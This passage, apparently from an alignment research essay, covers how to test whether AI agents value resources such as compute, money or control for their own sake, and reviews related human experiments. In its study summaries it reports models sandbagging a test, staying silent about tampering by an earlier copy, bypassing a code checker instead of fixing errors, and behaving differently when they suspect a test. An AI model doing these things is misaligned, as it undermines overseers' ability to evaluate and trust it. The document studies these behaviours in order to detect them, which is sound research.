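If the agent accepts the useful processors in 90 runs out of 100, the goal-irrelevant ones in 5 and the blank file in 5, it understands the offers and wants compute only as a means. If it accepts the goal-irrelevant processors in 40 runs and the blank file in 5, the gap of 35 runs needs another explanation, which might be a desire for compute, a habit of acquiring it or doubt about the four-program limit. If it accepts all three offers in 90 runs, it probably just accepts offers. If it turns down even the useful processors, it either hasn't understood the offers or cares more about the five invoices than the tester supposed, so its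 refusal of the others is weak evidence that it wants compute only as a means.

### A miser, an anxious employee and a curious agent

A miser shipwrecked on a desert island swims out to the wreck every morning to fetch more gold coins. No ship will ever come, so he can't spend them. He could still use them to weigh down a fishing net or to flash a signal in the sun, so they serve no end only if he has plenty of stones for the net and has given up on rescue.

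Suppose he keeps swimming for the coins. As with Mill's miser, any pleasure he takes in simply having them counts as part of having them, not as a separate outcome. But if he enjoys them because counting them passes the evenings, he is putting them to an ordinary use, and shells would work just as well. A tester could check this by leaving a heap of shells on the beach and seeing whether he still swims for the coins.

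An employee may accept a useless badge for fear of seeming rude. Taking the badge then serves another end, keeping the tester happy, so the badge isn't goal-irrelevant. Concern about the tester's reaction can also make an agent refuse a resource. In one run by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that violating policy would make it fail an alignment test. A model that leaves a resource alone for this reason may still want it. The researchers found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but a model can suspect one without mentioning it.

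The blank file helps here because an agent that accepts processors just to be agreeable should accept the file too. But if the agent guesses that the tester is interested only in processors, the file doesn't help, and the tester has to hide the choice from anyone the agent wants to please. The agent also has to believe that the choice is hidden.

An agent may also take a useless resource to find out more about the test. Suppose it must later choose between two procedures, one that works only on a live system and one that works only in a simulation. It thinks it is equally likely to be on either, and success is worth 10, so without more information it can expect 5. If trying the marketing password would reveal which system it is on, it could expect 10, so the password is worth up to 5 even if it opens nothing. Tarsney explains that free information never reduces what an agent can bring about,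 because the agent can always ignore it and act as it would have done anyway. The tester can remove this use by telling the agent which system it is on before it chooses. This also satisfies an agent that is merely curious, which offering the password after the last decision would not do.

### Whether useless money is still money

Critics can object that these tests remove the thing they are meant to study. If a tester stops everyone from accepting money and the agent loses interest in it, the agent may still have valued money for its own sake, because what remains may no longer be money, only paper.

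Theories of money give this objection some support. One theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance* (2018) treats money as a commodity that serves as a means of exchange, a unit for measuring prices and a store of value. Another treats it as a token of a promise that people trust and accept from one another. Massin's *The Pure Commodity Theory of Money* defines money as any lasting thing that people use as a medium of exchange. A token that nobody accepts isn't money on any of these views.

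Philosophers have described desires that would cause this trouble. Christine Korsgaard argues in *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012) that the difference between ends and means is not the same as the difference between what is valuable in itself and what gets its value from elsewhere. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen quote her examples of mink coats and enameled frying pans in *A Distinction in Value*. People may value these things partly for their own sakes, but only if they are useful, so nobody would treasure the coat if people never felt the cold.

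Shelly Kagan's *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998) suggests that a thing's value for its own sake may depend partly on its usefulness. Kagan's example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, which people can go on treasuring long after it did its useful work. Someone who loves money in this way will still want it when it can no longer buy anything, and a devaluation test can detect that. But someone who loves money as people love the coat will lose interest, just like a person who only ever wanted to spend it. If desires of this second kind are common, an agent that stops pursuing a devalued resource gives weaker evidence against a terminal goal than the earlier calculation suggested.

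Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, denies that these objects are valuable for their own sakes. The coat is valuable partly because it keeps people warm, and warmth is valuable because of something else, so the coat's value derives from other things. He thinks the value of such objects is better described as sentimental. If he is right, an agent that loses interest in money once it becomes useless never valued it for its own sake, and the devaluation test gives the correct answer.

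But Tucker's argument is about what is valuable, while a tester wants to know what an agent desires. An agent could have a desire like the coat lover's whether or not philosophers agree that its object is valuable for its own sake. This would matter in practice because money and compute are nearly always useful outside the laboratory. An agent that loved compute only while it was useful would not hoard it in the test, but would hoard it almost everywhere else.

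A better reply is to keep the resource working but make it redundant by meeting the same need another way. Korsgaard observes that people who want mink coats won't swap them for plastic parkas, even if the parkas are warmer. The coat still works, but the parka makes it unnecessary for warmth. People who refuse the swap want more from the coat than warmth, but they may still want it as a means to something else, such as impressing the neighbors. How well this reply works depends on the resource.

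A tester can make money useless to an agent while it remains money, as long as the tester avoids tokens that never bought anything. *John Searle’s ontology of money, and its critics* explains Searle's view that paper counts as money because people collectively recognize it as money. Mäki thinks that money depends on a larger institutional structure instead. On either view, a castaway's dollar is still money even though the castaway can't spend it. It is less clear what Massin should think about a dollar that nobody will ever spend again. A tester can avoid that question with a shop that sells each customer at most $100 of goods. An agent with $1,000 that it can't lose, give away or spend elsewhere has no use for another dollar, but the shop would still accept that dollar.

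The reply also works for compute, as long as the processors run. In the invoice test, all sixty processors do real work, even though four would be enough. If a tester instead reserved sixty processors in the agent's name and ran nothing on them, the test would show only whether the agent values having them reserved. The reply applies even more easily to survival, because a program can keep running when it can no longer affect anything outside its machine, although people may disagree about whether a restarted copy is the same program.

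If power means what an agent can bring about, the objection succeeds, because useless power of that kind is a contradiction. A tester can still study whether an agent wants to be the one who decides. Suppose a city council knows whether the agent prefers a library or a stadium, and will build the one the agent prefers. The tester offers to sell the agent the deciding vote in secret. An agent that pays wants to make the decision itself, since the city gets the same building either way. An agent that declines may still want power in the sense of getting its way, which the council already gives it.

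## Whether the agent believes the resource is useless

A tester can make sixty extra processors useless to the invoice agent by limiting it to four programs, blocking transfers and wiping the machine. But the agent's choice depends on what it thinks the processors can do. If it thinks somebody may lift the limit, it has an instrumental reason to take them. In the formula V = T + p × E, p is the agent's own estimate, so the restrictions lower p only once the agent knows that they make the processors useless. Similarly, some rats that had been ill after drinking sugar solution kept working for it until they tasted it again, apparently because they hadn't yet found out that they disliked it.

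Disbelief belongs, along with habit, to explanation A, which remained the likeliest in the earlier calculation even when the resource served no end.

### What a one percent doubt is worth

Suppose a tester closes the only exchange where an agent can spend its coins, tells the agent so, and then offers it another bag of coins. The agent must give up 0.5 units of value to get the bag, which would be worth 100 if the exchange were still open. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it is. Taking the bag therefore has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent takes it, even though it wants coins only to spend them.

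The agent gains by buying the resource whenever qB is greater than c, where q is the probability it gives to the tester being wrong, B is what the resource would be worth in that case, and c is the price. With these numbers, buying is worthwhile if q is above 0.5%. Buying a cellar key that costs the same and leads to wine worth 10 is worthwhile only if q is above 5%, so an agent with a 1% doubt would buy the resource but not the key.

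Convergently useful resources are the most affected because their B is so large. A key gets the agent only one bottle if the lock works after all, whereas coins can buy whatever the agent wants most if the exchange is open. Compute and power can also serve many ends, and an agent that wrongly gives up its own survival may lose every later chance to pursue its ends.

Experience can reduce the doubt, but slowly. Suppose the agent starts with no idea how often the exchange works and treats every success rate as equally likely. After n failed attempts to spend a coin, it should give the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of working, according to Laplace's rule of succession. It takes 18 failures to reduce the doubt to 5%, which is low enough for the key, but 198 to reduce it to 0.5%.

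Raising the price is quicker, but a price high enough to rule out doubt as the reason for buying also hides weak terminal desires. At a price of 2, the agent with a 1% doubt no longer buys, because it expects to gain only 1. But an agent with the same doubt that also wants coins for their own sake, with a strength of 0.8, doesn't buy either, because 0.8 + 1 is less than 2.

The tester can instead measure the doubt, q, and the desire, T, separately by varying B, the amount the bag would be worth if the exchange were open. The most an agent will pay is T + qB, and T doesn't depend on B. Suppose the agent pays up to 1.5 when B is 100 and up to 0.6 when B is 10. Raising B by 90 raises the payment by 0.9, so q is 0.01 and T is 0.5.

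This method works best with invented coins, because the tester controls what they would buy. Nobody can set what real money or compute would be worth to an agent outside the test. The method also assumes that the agent doesn't value coins more for their own sake when they could buy more, as a person might treasure a coat only while it is useful.

### Misunderstanding and distrust

An agent may have misread the situation. Aditya and Gerson ran into this problem in a 2026 study. They gave the model DeepSeek R1 an easy math test, along with a note in which an earlier copy of the model explained that it had made the questions too easy so that nobody could judge the model's fitness for use in autonomous weapons. When they later asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious, it answered no in 46.9% of runs.

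R1 might have been hiding the tampering, or it might have thought the question didn't cover the note. The researchers therefore ran a version in which the earlier copy had tampered for fun, which gave R1 little reason to protect it. R1 kept quiet in only 1 of 86 runs of that version, so it had understood that the question covered the note.

A devaluation test needs a similar check of whether the agent understands that the resource is useless, one that its possible desire for the resource can't affect. The tester could ask the invoice agent whether another team with the same four-program limit should give up five sorted invoices for sixty processors. If the agent advises against the trade but takes the processors itself, it probably understands the limit.

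An agent can also understand a description without accepting it. When Aditya and Gerson added a sentence saying that a different math test was meant to measure R1's maximum ability, R1 still underperformed on purpose in 34.9% of runs, often after quoting the sentence and giving reasons to disregard it.

The tester can measure the agent's distrust with a bet. The agent chooses between one extra sorted invoice if the exchange stays shut and 200 extra if it is open. An agent that picks the single invoice thinks the chance that the exchange is open is less than 1 in 201, which is just below the 0.5% at which buying the coins becomes worthwhile. The reward is in invoices because an agent that loves coins might choose differently if the reward were in coins. The agent must trust the tester to deliver the reward, and an agent that doubts the tester about the exchange may doubt this too.

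### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that suspects a test may refuse a resource it wants or take one it doesn't want. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* collects innocent explanations for alarming AI behavior. It describes Gemini models that treated test scenarios as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences in which they should play along.

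A price also deters an agent less if the agent suspects that the scenario is staged. Suppose an agent has no desire for the processors, believes that they are useless and would lose 0.5 by taking them. If it is 90% sure that the scenario is staged, it expects to lose only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, because a staged invoice doesn't matter to it. If playing along in a staged scenario is worth even 0.06 to it, it expects to gain 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054, which is more than the expected loss, so it takes the processors.

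Models can often recognize tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from a pool of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked questions such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark. Given one transcript of each kind, Claude Opus 4.6 would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The figure for the weakest models was 76%, and guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it otherwise. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

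Models mention their suspicions far less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in under 5% of their reasoning texts in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very low rates but notes that such counts are only a lower limit on awareness.

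Anthropic has looked for this awareness inside its Claude models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states went through audit transcripts, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the models' behavior, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

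Evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem found that altering this awareness changed models' behavior by varying amounts and in different directions. Knecht and colleagues found that adding or deleting a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its answers.

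However, a recent model responded strongly to being told that it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but it suggests that older results may not carry over to newer models.

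A tester can add the same line to a devaluation test. If announcing the test changes how often the agent takes the useless resource, the agent's choices depend partly on whether it thinks it is being tested. If nothing changes, either the agent doesn't care whether it is being tested or it had already guessed that it was. To tell these apart, the tester can use Li and colleagues' method of mixing transcripts of the devaluation test with transcripts of real work and asking the same model which ones are tests.

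Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that knows what a test measures from one that only notices that its surroundings are artificial. They worry less about the second, because it doesn't know how to game the result. This is less reassuring for a devaluation test, because a model that thinks the invoices are invented has little reason to mind losing five of them, even if it doesn't know what the tester is measuring.

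### Unclear instructions and familiar objects

An agent may take a useless resource because it thinks it is supposed to. If the invoice agent's instructions include "prepare for next quarter," it may think that accepting the offered processors is part of the job. The usual check is to clarify the instructions and see whether the behavior stops. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* argues that if clarification stops an AI model from doing something its operators don't want, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation for the earlier behavior.

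But the clarification shouldn't forbid the behavior. If the tester says "don't take processors you don't need," an obedient agent that wants compute for its own sake will stop too. It is safer to say that the agent may accept or decline the offer and that the company has no preference.

Even small changes in wording can affect behavior, so a tester who rewrites the description of a resource should expect some change even if the resource's usefulness stays the same. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of 11 simulated situations for 23 models. Six of the features changed what a goal-driven model would stand to gain, such as whether its goals conflicted with those of its operators. The other six, such as the date of the scenario and instructions to consult humans, did not. The two groups explained about equal shares of the changes in how often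 models did things their operators hadn't approved.

An agent may also take a useless object because it is familiar. In a maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues, a language model sometimes picked up a key that opened nothing, perhaps because keys usually matter in games. The model may have acted from habit, or it may have believed the key would be useful later. To check for either, the tester can give the object an unfamiliar name and keep everything else the same. If the agent then ignores the object, the familiar name largely explains why the agent took it before. The bet on whether the resource works helps to separate habit from belief, because an agent that takes the key from habit should still bet that it opens nothing.

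### Five principles for designing a test

In a March 2026 post, Gerson and Aditya drew five design principles from building more than 20 test environments for language models:

1. The behavior should have several plausible causes, or no obvious one.
2. Well-known tendencies of the model, such as trained honesty, shouldn't easily predict it.
3. The instructions should have a single clear meaning.
4. Nothing in the environment should push the model toward the behavior.
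5. The situation should be realistic, and the model shouldn't suspect a test.

The first two principles suit Gerson and Aditya's aim, which was to find puzzling cases for investigators to practice on. Someone running a devaluation test instead wants as few explanations as possible and doesn't mind if the explanation is uninteresting. The other three principles concern what the agent believes. Clear instructions prevent misunderstanding, a neutral environment keeps the agent from inferring that it should take the resource, and realism reduces suspicion. Gerson and Aditya say these three are likely to be useful for studying models' values.

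The example for the fifth principle is a number-guessing game whose source code reveals where the answer is stored. Some models read the answer file, but they may have taken it for part of the puzzle, because no competent tester would leave the answer there by accident.

Useless resources are hard to make realistic, because people seldom offer, let alone sell, an agent processors it can't use. The more often the tester repeats that the processors are useless, the more the agent may wonder why they are on offer. It may help to choose resources that become useless in ordinary life, such as credit with a supplier that has closed or a password for a system the company is about to switch off. The agent can then learn from the company's records that the resource is useless, without the tester pointing it out.

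### Reading beliefs from activations

Researchers can look for an agent's beliefs in its *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text, instead of inferring them from what the agent does or says. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model. The model read a text version of a maze and moved one step at a time toward a goal square.

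Arghal and colleagues recorded activations just before the model began to reason about its move. They trained a much smaller network to predict from these activations whether each square contained a wall, open floor, the goal or the agent. Together, the predictions formed a map of the maze as the model seemed to represent it. The map was right about roughly 70% of squares. Even in the largest mazes, it placed the goal less than two steps from its true position on average.

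The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded one, ranging from 37.4% in the mazes with the most walls to 88.4% in nearly open ones. Many of the errors therefore look like those of an agent that was trying to reach the goal but was mistaken about its location.

Some of the agreement may be chance, since there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good. Across all moves, the decoded map also fitted the model's behavior slightly worse than the real maze did. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurry picture to one position each for the goal and the agent. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but that also made it easier for a move to count as right.

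In a devaluation test, a tester could train a similar decoder on tasks where the exchange is clearly open or clearly shut, then apply it when the agent decides whether to buy coins. If the decoder indicated "open" whenever the agent bought coins and "shut" whenever it didn't, a belief that the exchange was open would explain the purchases better than valuing coins for their own sake would.

However, the decoder would have to be far more precise than this one. An agent may buy the coins if it has a 1% doubt but not if it has a 0.1% doubt, and a decoder that gets three squares in ten wrong is unlikely to tell the two apart. The map's accuracy also fell when a test would need it, from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterward, just before it acted.

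Finding information in the activations does not prove that the agent uses it. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a maze where the goal or the agent was in a different place, the model's moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once. Using a decoder also requires access to the model's activations, which most outside testers of the leading commercial models don't have.

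### Guessing the motive, then testing the guess

*Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes how to test whether a model's alarming behavior has a harmful motive. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to form hypotheses. They then change the environment in ways that would affect the behavior under one hypothesis but not under another. Since nobody knows the true motive, they rely on agreement among several independent experiments.

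For an invoice agent that pays for sixty useless processors, the second step could look like this:

| Possible reason | Change to the test | Result if this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| It doubts the four-program limit | Make the processors worth less if the limit fails | It takes them less often |
| It thinks the company wants it to | State that the company has no preference | It takes them less often |
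| It takes the offer for a puzzle | Present the processors as ordinary leftover hardware | It takes them less often |
| It associates processors with success | Give them an unfamiliar name | It takes them less often |
| It wants compute for its own sake | Make all four changes | It keeps taking them |

The post on misalignment warning shots describes a similar experiment. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic code checker to a project and save its work, but errors already in the code blocked the save. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the checker instead of fixing the errors. If it was avoiding work, it should have done this less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. When the investigators described the situation to the model from the outside, it never recommended leaving the errors in place, so it probably hadn't misread its instructions.

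Aditya and Gerson used the procedure to test whether a belief or a motive explained R1's silence about the easy math test. R1 stayed silent 46.9% of the time when an earlier copy of itself had done the tampering, but only 7.4% of the time when a whistleblowing employee had. R1 might have trusted a note from itself more, or it might have wanted to act consistently with its earlier self. Its reasoning expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in the two versions, 12.2% and 16.6%, so trust couldn't explain much of the difference in silence.

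A model's stated reasons are a good source of hypotheses but a poor guide to which one matters most. In another of their experiments, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors and discovered that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It warned the investors in 65% of runs. It cited protecting investors 97% of the time and ethical concerns 84%. Yet removing the ethical problem reduced the warnings to 35%, while removing the risk to investors reduced them by only about ten percentage points.

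The email experiment also shows how one motive can hide another, as rival ends do in a devaluation test. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the warning rate only from 65% to 59%, which suggested that the country hardly mattered. After Aditya and Gerson removed the ethical and legal problems and a hint that the company was misleading investors, the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. A tester who changes one thing at a time could likewise wrongly conclude that the agent's doubt about the four-program limit has no effect, if a wish to please the company is enough by itself to make the agent take the processors.

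## Experiments with people on useless earnings, open options, control and information

Psychologists and economists have run tests on people that would be hard to run on a suspicious AI model, because a volunteer will probably believe an experimenter who says, for example, that leftover chocolates must stay in the laboratory. They have offered people earnings, options and information that had lost their usual uses. When they tested control over a decision, they instead left it useful and measured how much money people gave up to keep it. People gave something up in every case, but wanting the thing for its own sake is seldom the only explanation.

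### Chocolates that nobody could take home

In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee, Zhang, Cai and colleagues asked whether people keep earning after they have enough. This is hard to settle outside a laboratory, because someone who works long hours may be saving for retirement, an emergency or their children. Hsee and colleagues tried to remove all such reasons.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes the first experiment. Each participant sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music and could earn chocolates by pressing a button that interrupted the music with a short noise like wood being sawed. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 presses, while low earners needed 120. Participants could eat their chocolates afterward, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any leftovers away.

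The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. The low earners earned 2.5. The high earners don't seem to have earned too many because they misjudged their appetite. Aubrey Daniels writes in a blog post, also called *Overearning*, that participants estimated before they started that they could eat just under four.

Hsee and colleagues attribute the surplus to "mindless accumulation", in which people work until they are tired instead of until they have enough. This is a form of explanation A, habit or association, and not a desire for chocolates as such. It fits the numbers only partly. On average, high earners pressed the button about 214 times (10.7 × 20) and low earners about 300 times (2.5 × 120). If both groups had pressed until they were sick of the noise, the totals should have been about equal. The high earners stopped sooner, but they still pressed more than the 86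 times needed to earn all the chocolates they ate.

A second experiment gives better evidence of mindlessness. Participants earned jokes, and the computer then showed them all of those jokes in three minutes. Extra jokes were worse than useless, because each one left less time to read the others. The ideal number averaged 6.6, which allows about 27 seconds per joke. Participants who went straight to work earned 11.3, or about 16 seconds per joke. Those who first thought about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and reported being happier.

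So a moment's thought removed almost all of the surplus. If the participants had wanted a large stock of jokes for its own sake, they should still have wanted it after thinking. The same prompt would be easy to add to other devaluation tests. It may need careful wording, though, because estimating how much one can use is different from deciding how much to earn. The chocolate earners had apparently estimated how much they could eat and still earned far more.

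People might also have kept pressing because they enjoyed it. *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a further experiment in which some participants were told after earning 12 chocolates that they had reached their limit. They listened to less noise and more music than participants without a limit, and rated themselves as happier, so enjoyment of the work is an unlikely motive.

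Participants may still have had instrumental reasons to keep earning. A person who expects to eat four chocolates might sensibly earn six in case they taste better than expected, although this hardly justifies earning eleven. Some participants may have thought the experimenter wanted them to press, or treated the total as a score to beat. The experiment was also short, and people who had thrown away six chocolates one day might well earn fewer the next. Pigeons working for tokens took a few sessions to stop after the tokens could no longer be exchanged for anything.

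Daniels thinks the study has too many flaws to take seriously and objects to its narrow scope and sweeping conclusions. The complaint about the conclusions applies more to the press coverage than to Hsee, who told Chicago Booth Review that his team was not claiming that the result applies directly to real life. He also defended the artificial setting, arguing that if people still earn too much after you remove their reasons to earn more, the overearning is real. That is true, but it doesn't show what causes the overearning.

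### Doors that shrink

Having options is useful for almost any end, which is why, under the power-seeking theorems, the robot has more power in a room where it can do more. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) tested whether people will pay for options that aren't worth having.

Their participants played a computer game with three doors. Clicking on a door took the player into a room, and each further click in the room paid a few cents, drawn at random. Players had 100 clicks in all. Clicking on a door paid nothing, so every change of room cost one payment. For half the players, the doors were always available. For the rest, each click shrank the two doors they weren't using by a fifteenth of their original width, so a door left unused for 15 clicks in a row disappeared for good. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

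In the first experiment, with 157 people, all three rooms paid 3 cents per click on average. Players whose doors could vanish changed rooms an average of 16.7 times, compared with 7.5 times for the other players. Those whose doors could vanish earned 14% less than they would have by staying in one room throughout, and the others earned 8% less.

These players didn't know that the rooms were equally good, so they had some reason to look around and to keep the doors open while they did. Shin and Ariely therefore ran a second experiment with 105 people and 50 clicks each. Some players got 50 practice clicks first. Others read in the instructions that all three rooms paid the same on average, and saw a graph of how the payments varied. Practice and instructions each reduced switching somewhat, but players still switched more when doors could vanish. The effect of the threat was not significantly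 smaller than for players who got neither. With about 17 people in each of six conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

The players who saw the graph didn't know which room was which, so anyone who preferred steady payments to erratic ones still had a reason to search. Shin and Ariely looked for switches that made little sense as a search, such as entering a room, clicking once and going straight back, which uses three clicks to get one more sample. Players with vanishing doors did this 0.36 times on average, and the others 0.07 times. The difference supports their view that people overinvest in options, but such visits were too rare to account for most of the extra switching.

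A third experiment, with 86 people, added a fee of 3 cents for each change of room. The threat of vanishing doors still raised the average number of switches from 5.4 to 13.3 across the fee and no-fee conditions. Shin and Ariely say that the fee doubled the cost of switching, but they list the average payment in this experiment as 10 cents, which would mean the cost rose only from 10 cents to 13.

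The fourth experiment comes closest to making an option irrelevant to the player's goal. Its 91 players had rooms that paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average. In three of the conditions, a player could bring back a vanished door by clicking on a box, which also took the player into the room. When this was free, a player lost nothing when a door vanished, because clicking on the box did what clicking on the door would have done.

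| What happens to neglected doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| They stay open | 6.06 |
| They vanish for good | 12.76 |
| They vanish, and reopening is free | 10.38 |
| They vanish, and reopening costs 6 cents | 13.00 |
| They vanish, and reopening costs 30 cents | 12.12 |

Players who could reopen doors for free still switched significantly more than players whose doors stayed open. Shin and Ariely conclude that people mainly dislike seeing an option disappear, and that a desire for flexibility plays a smaller part. If so, the experiment is evidence against a terminal desire for options. A player who wanted options for their own sake would have been content to let doors close when reopening them was free, since every room remained available.

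But the players may not have taken in what the box did. Shin and Ariely see the lack of a significant difference between reopening fees as a sign that nobody was weighing costs against benefits. The fee would also have had little effect if few players were thinking about the box. A player who had forgotten about it would protect the doors as if they vanished for good. The free condition also had the fewest switches of the three, about a third of the way from 12.76 to 6.06, although groups of this size can differ that much by chance.

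Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect and found conditions that change it. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When all the rooms gave the same number of points on average, players whose doors could vanish still changed rooms about four times in the last ten clicks, when keeping a door open had almost no further use. They typically finished with four to six doors open. When some rooms gave 5 points per click and others 3 or 1, players typically kept only one to three open. So people can let options go when they can tell that those options are worse.

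In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) had 63 students play slot machines in three imaginary casinos. They told the students that payoffs would fall as they kept playing in one casino, rise in another and stay about the same in the third, but each machine's average payoff actually stayed level in all three. In the casino where they expected steady payoffs, students switched rooms 8.9 times if neglected rooms could close and 5.5 times if they couldn't. The threat of closure had its largest effect where students expected payoffs to fall, which is where a spare room would have been most useful.

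Whether the students protected their options therefore depended partly on how useful they expected the options to be, and they could be wrong about that. Neth and colleagues suggest that keeping options open makes sense outside the laboratory, where a good source of food often runs out. Someone who does the same in a game where it doesn't help is following a generally sound policy but misunderstands the game, which is another case of explanation A.

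### What people give up to stay in charge

In 1998 a merger between the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham, which would have been the largest in history, collapsed because the top executives couldn't agree on who would decide what. They may have loved being in charge, but control over a drug company also brings pay, security and the chance to back research they believed in. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) devised a way to measure in money how much people value control itself, without removing any of its usual effects.

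In a two-player game, one player, the principal, starts with the right to run a project. Whoever ends up with this right chooses between two versions of the project, one usually better for the principal and the other for the second player. That person also chooses an effort level, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. More effort costs more, and only the person in charge pays for it. The project's outcome affects both players' earnings.

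The measurement has four steps:

1. Each player privately states which version and how much effort they would choose if they were in charge. These choices are binding.
2. The principal names the minimum effort required of the second player. If the second player's stated effort reaches this minimum, the second player takes charge. Otherwise the principal stays in charge.
3. The experimenters turn the principal's answers into two gambles. One has the odds and payoffs that result if the principal stays in charge. The other has those that result if the second player takes charge and makes exactly the minimum effort.
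4. Later, the principal sees the two gambles with no mention of the game, and says what sure sum would be as good as each.

The second step gives the principal a reason not to exaggerate. The second player has already chosen an effort level, so a high demand can't make that person work harder. It can only leave the principal in charge when the principal would rather have handed over, while a demand that is too low risks handing over when the principal would rather have stayed in charge. The principal therefore does best to demand the effort at which staying in charge and handing over are equally attractive.

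Suppose a principal who stays in charge would choose a 50% chance of success, giving up 10 points for the effort, and would get 180 points for a success and 100 for a failure. Staying in charge is then worth 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 130 points on average. If the principal hands over, the second player's preferred version gives the principal 160 points for a success and 100 for a failure, with no deduction for effort. Handing over would therefore also be worth 130 points if the second player's effort were 50%. But suppose the principal demands at least 75%. Handing over at 75% is worth 0.75 × 160 + 0.25 × 100 = 145 points, yet the principal regards it as no better than staying in charge for 130. The principal therefore values being in charge at 15 points, apart from its effect on the payoffs.

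Averages are misleading if the principal dislikes risk, because the two gambles aren't equally risky, so the fourth step asks the principal to value each one. In the formula V = T + p × E, the two valuations measure what control is worth as a means, and the difference between them is T.

Principals had treated the two gambles as equal when control was at stake, but when it wasn't, they valued the gamble from handing over control 16.7% more, on average, than the gamble from keeping it. Bartling and colleagues found this effect in all ten versions of the game, which had different payoffs and costs. Most participants placed a positive value on control, and those who valued it highly in one version tended to do so in others, so the result isn't just noise in people's answers.

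Principals also valued control more when the stakes were larger and when the two players' interests were more closely aligned. The second finding seems odd, since an aligned partner is the safest person to hand control to, but it weakens the argument that principals kept control because they feared how the other player would use it.

A few instrumental explanations remain. A principal might dread blaming somebody else for a failure, or might think a 50% chance is better when it comes from their own choice. The method also assumes that people value a gamble the same way inside and outside the game. If a gamble just feels different when another person has set its odds, the difference will look like a value placed on control.

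It is also unclear what the principals valued. Being in charge let them choose freely, affect another person's earnings and keep that person from affecting theirs. Neri and Rommeswinkel designed an experiment to separate these three and found that the value of decision rights comes more from the wish to avoid interference than from a preference for freedom or power. For many people, then, control may be a means to being left alone. Matching the money doesn't remove that motive, because being left alone isn't a financial gain. A tester could add a third arrangement in which a coin or a computer decides, so that the principal has neither control nor a person interfering.

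Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *Preferences for Power*, studied power over other people. In their Power Game, a substantial fraction of participants accepted lower payoffs to determine what others got, with no benefit to themselves. Pikulina and Tergiman report that the choices can't be explained by generosity or spite, which would make power a means to making another person richer or poorer, or by mistakes, confusion or a wish to send a signal. People paid more when they determined the others' outcomes directly, and the amount also depended on how much discretion they had.

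This result and Neri and Rommeswinkel's can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Most people may care more about being left alone than about having power over others, while some may still be willing to pay for that power. In general population samples from six countries, Gomez-Martinez and Herz's *Who Wants Power?* found a preference for influence over other people's outcomes, after controlling for everything the influence could bring about, and large differences between individuals. A tester therefore can't rely on the average to set a starting probability that a given person wants power for its own sake.

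### Paying to know early

Information is another resource that is useful almost everywhere, because knowing more usually helps people make better choices. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Daniel Bennett and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would pay for information they couldn't use. Across two experiments, 80 participants waited to learn whether they had won a lottery and could pay to find out sooner. Paying didn't change the odds, and everyone eventually learned the result. Many participants still gave up part of their winnings to find out early.

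The lottery players had no practical reason to pay for early information because they could not act on it, unlike a patient who gets a test result a week early and can book time off work or start treatment. Bennett and colleagues found that a model in which people dislike long periods of uncertainty explained the players' choices well.

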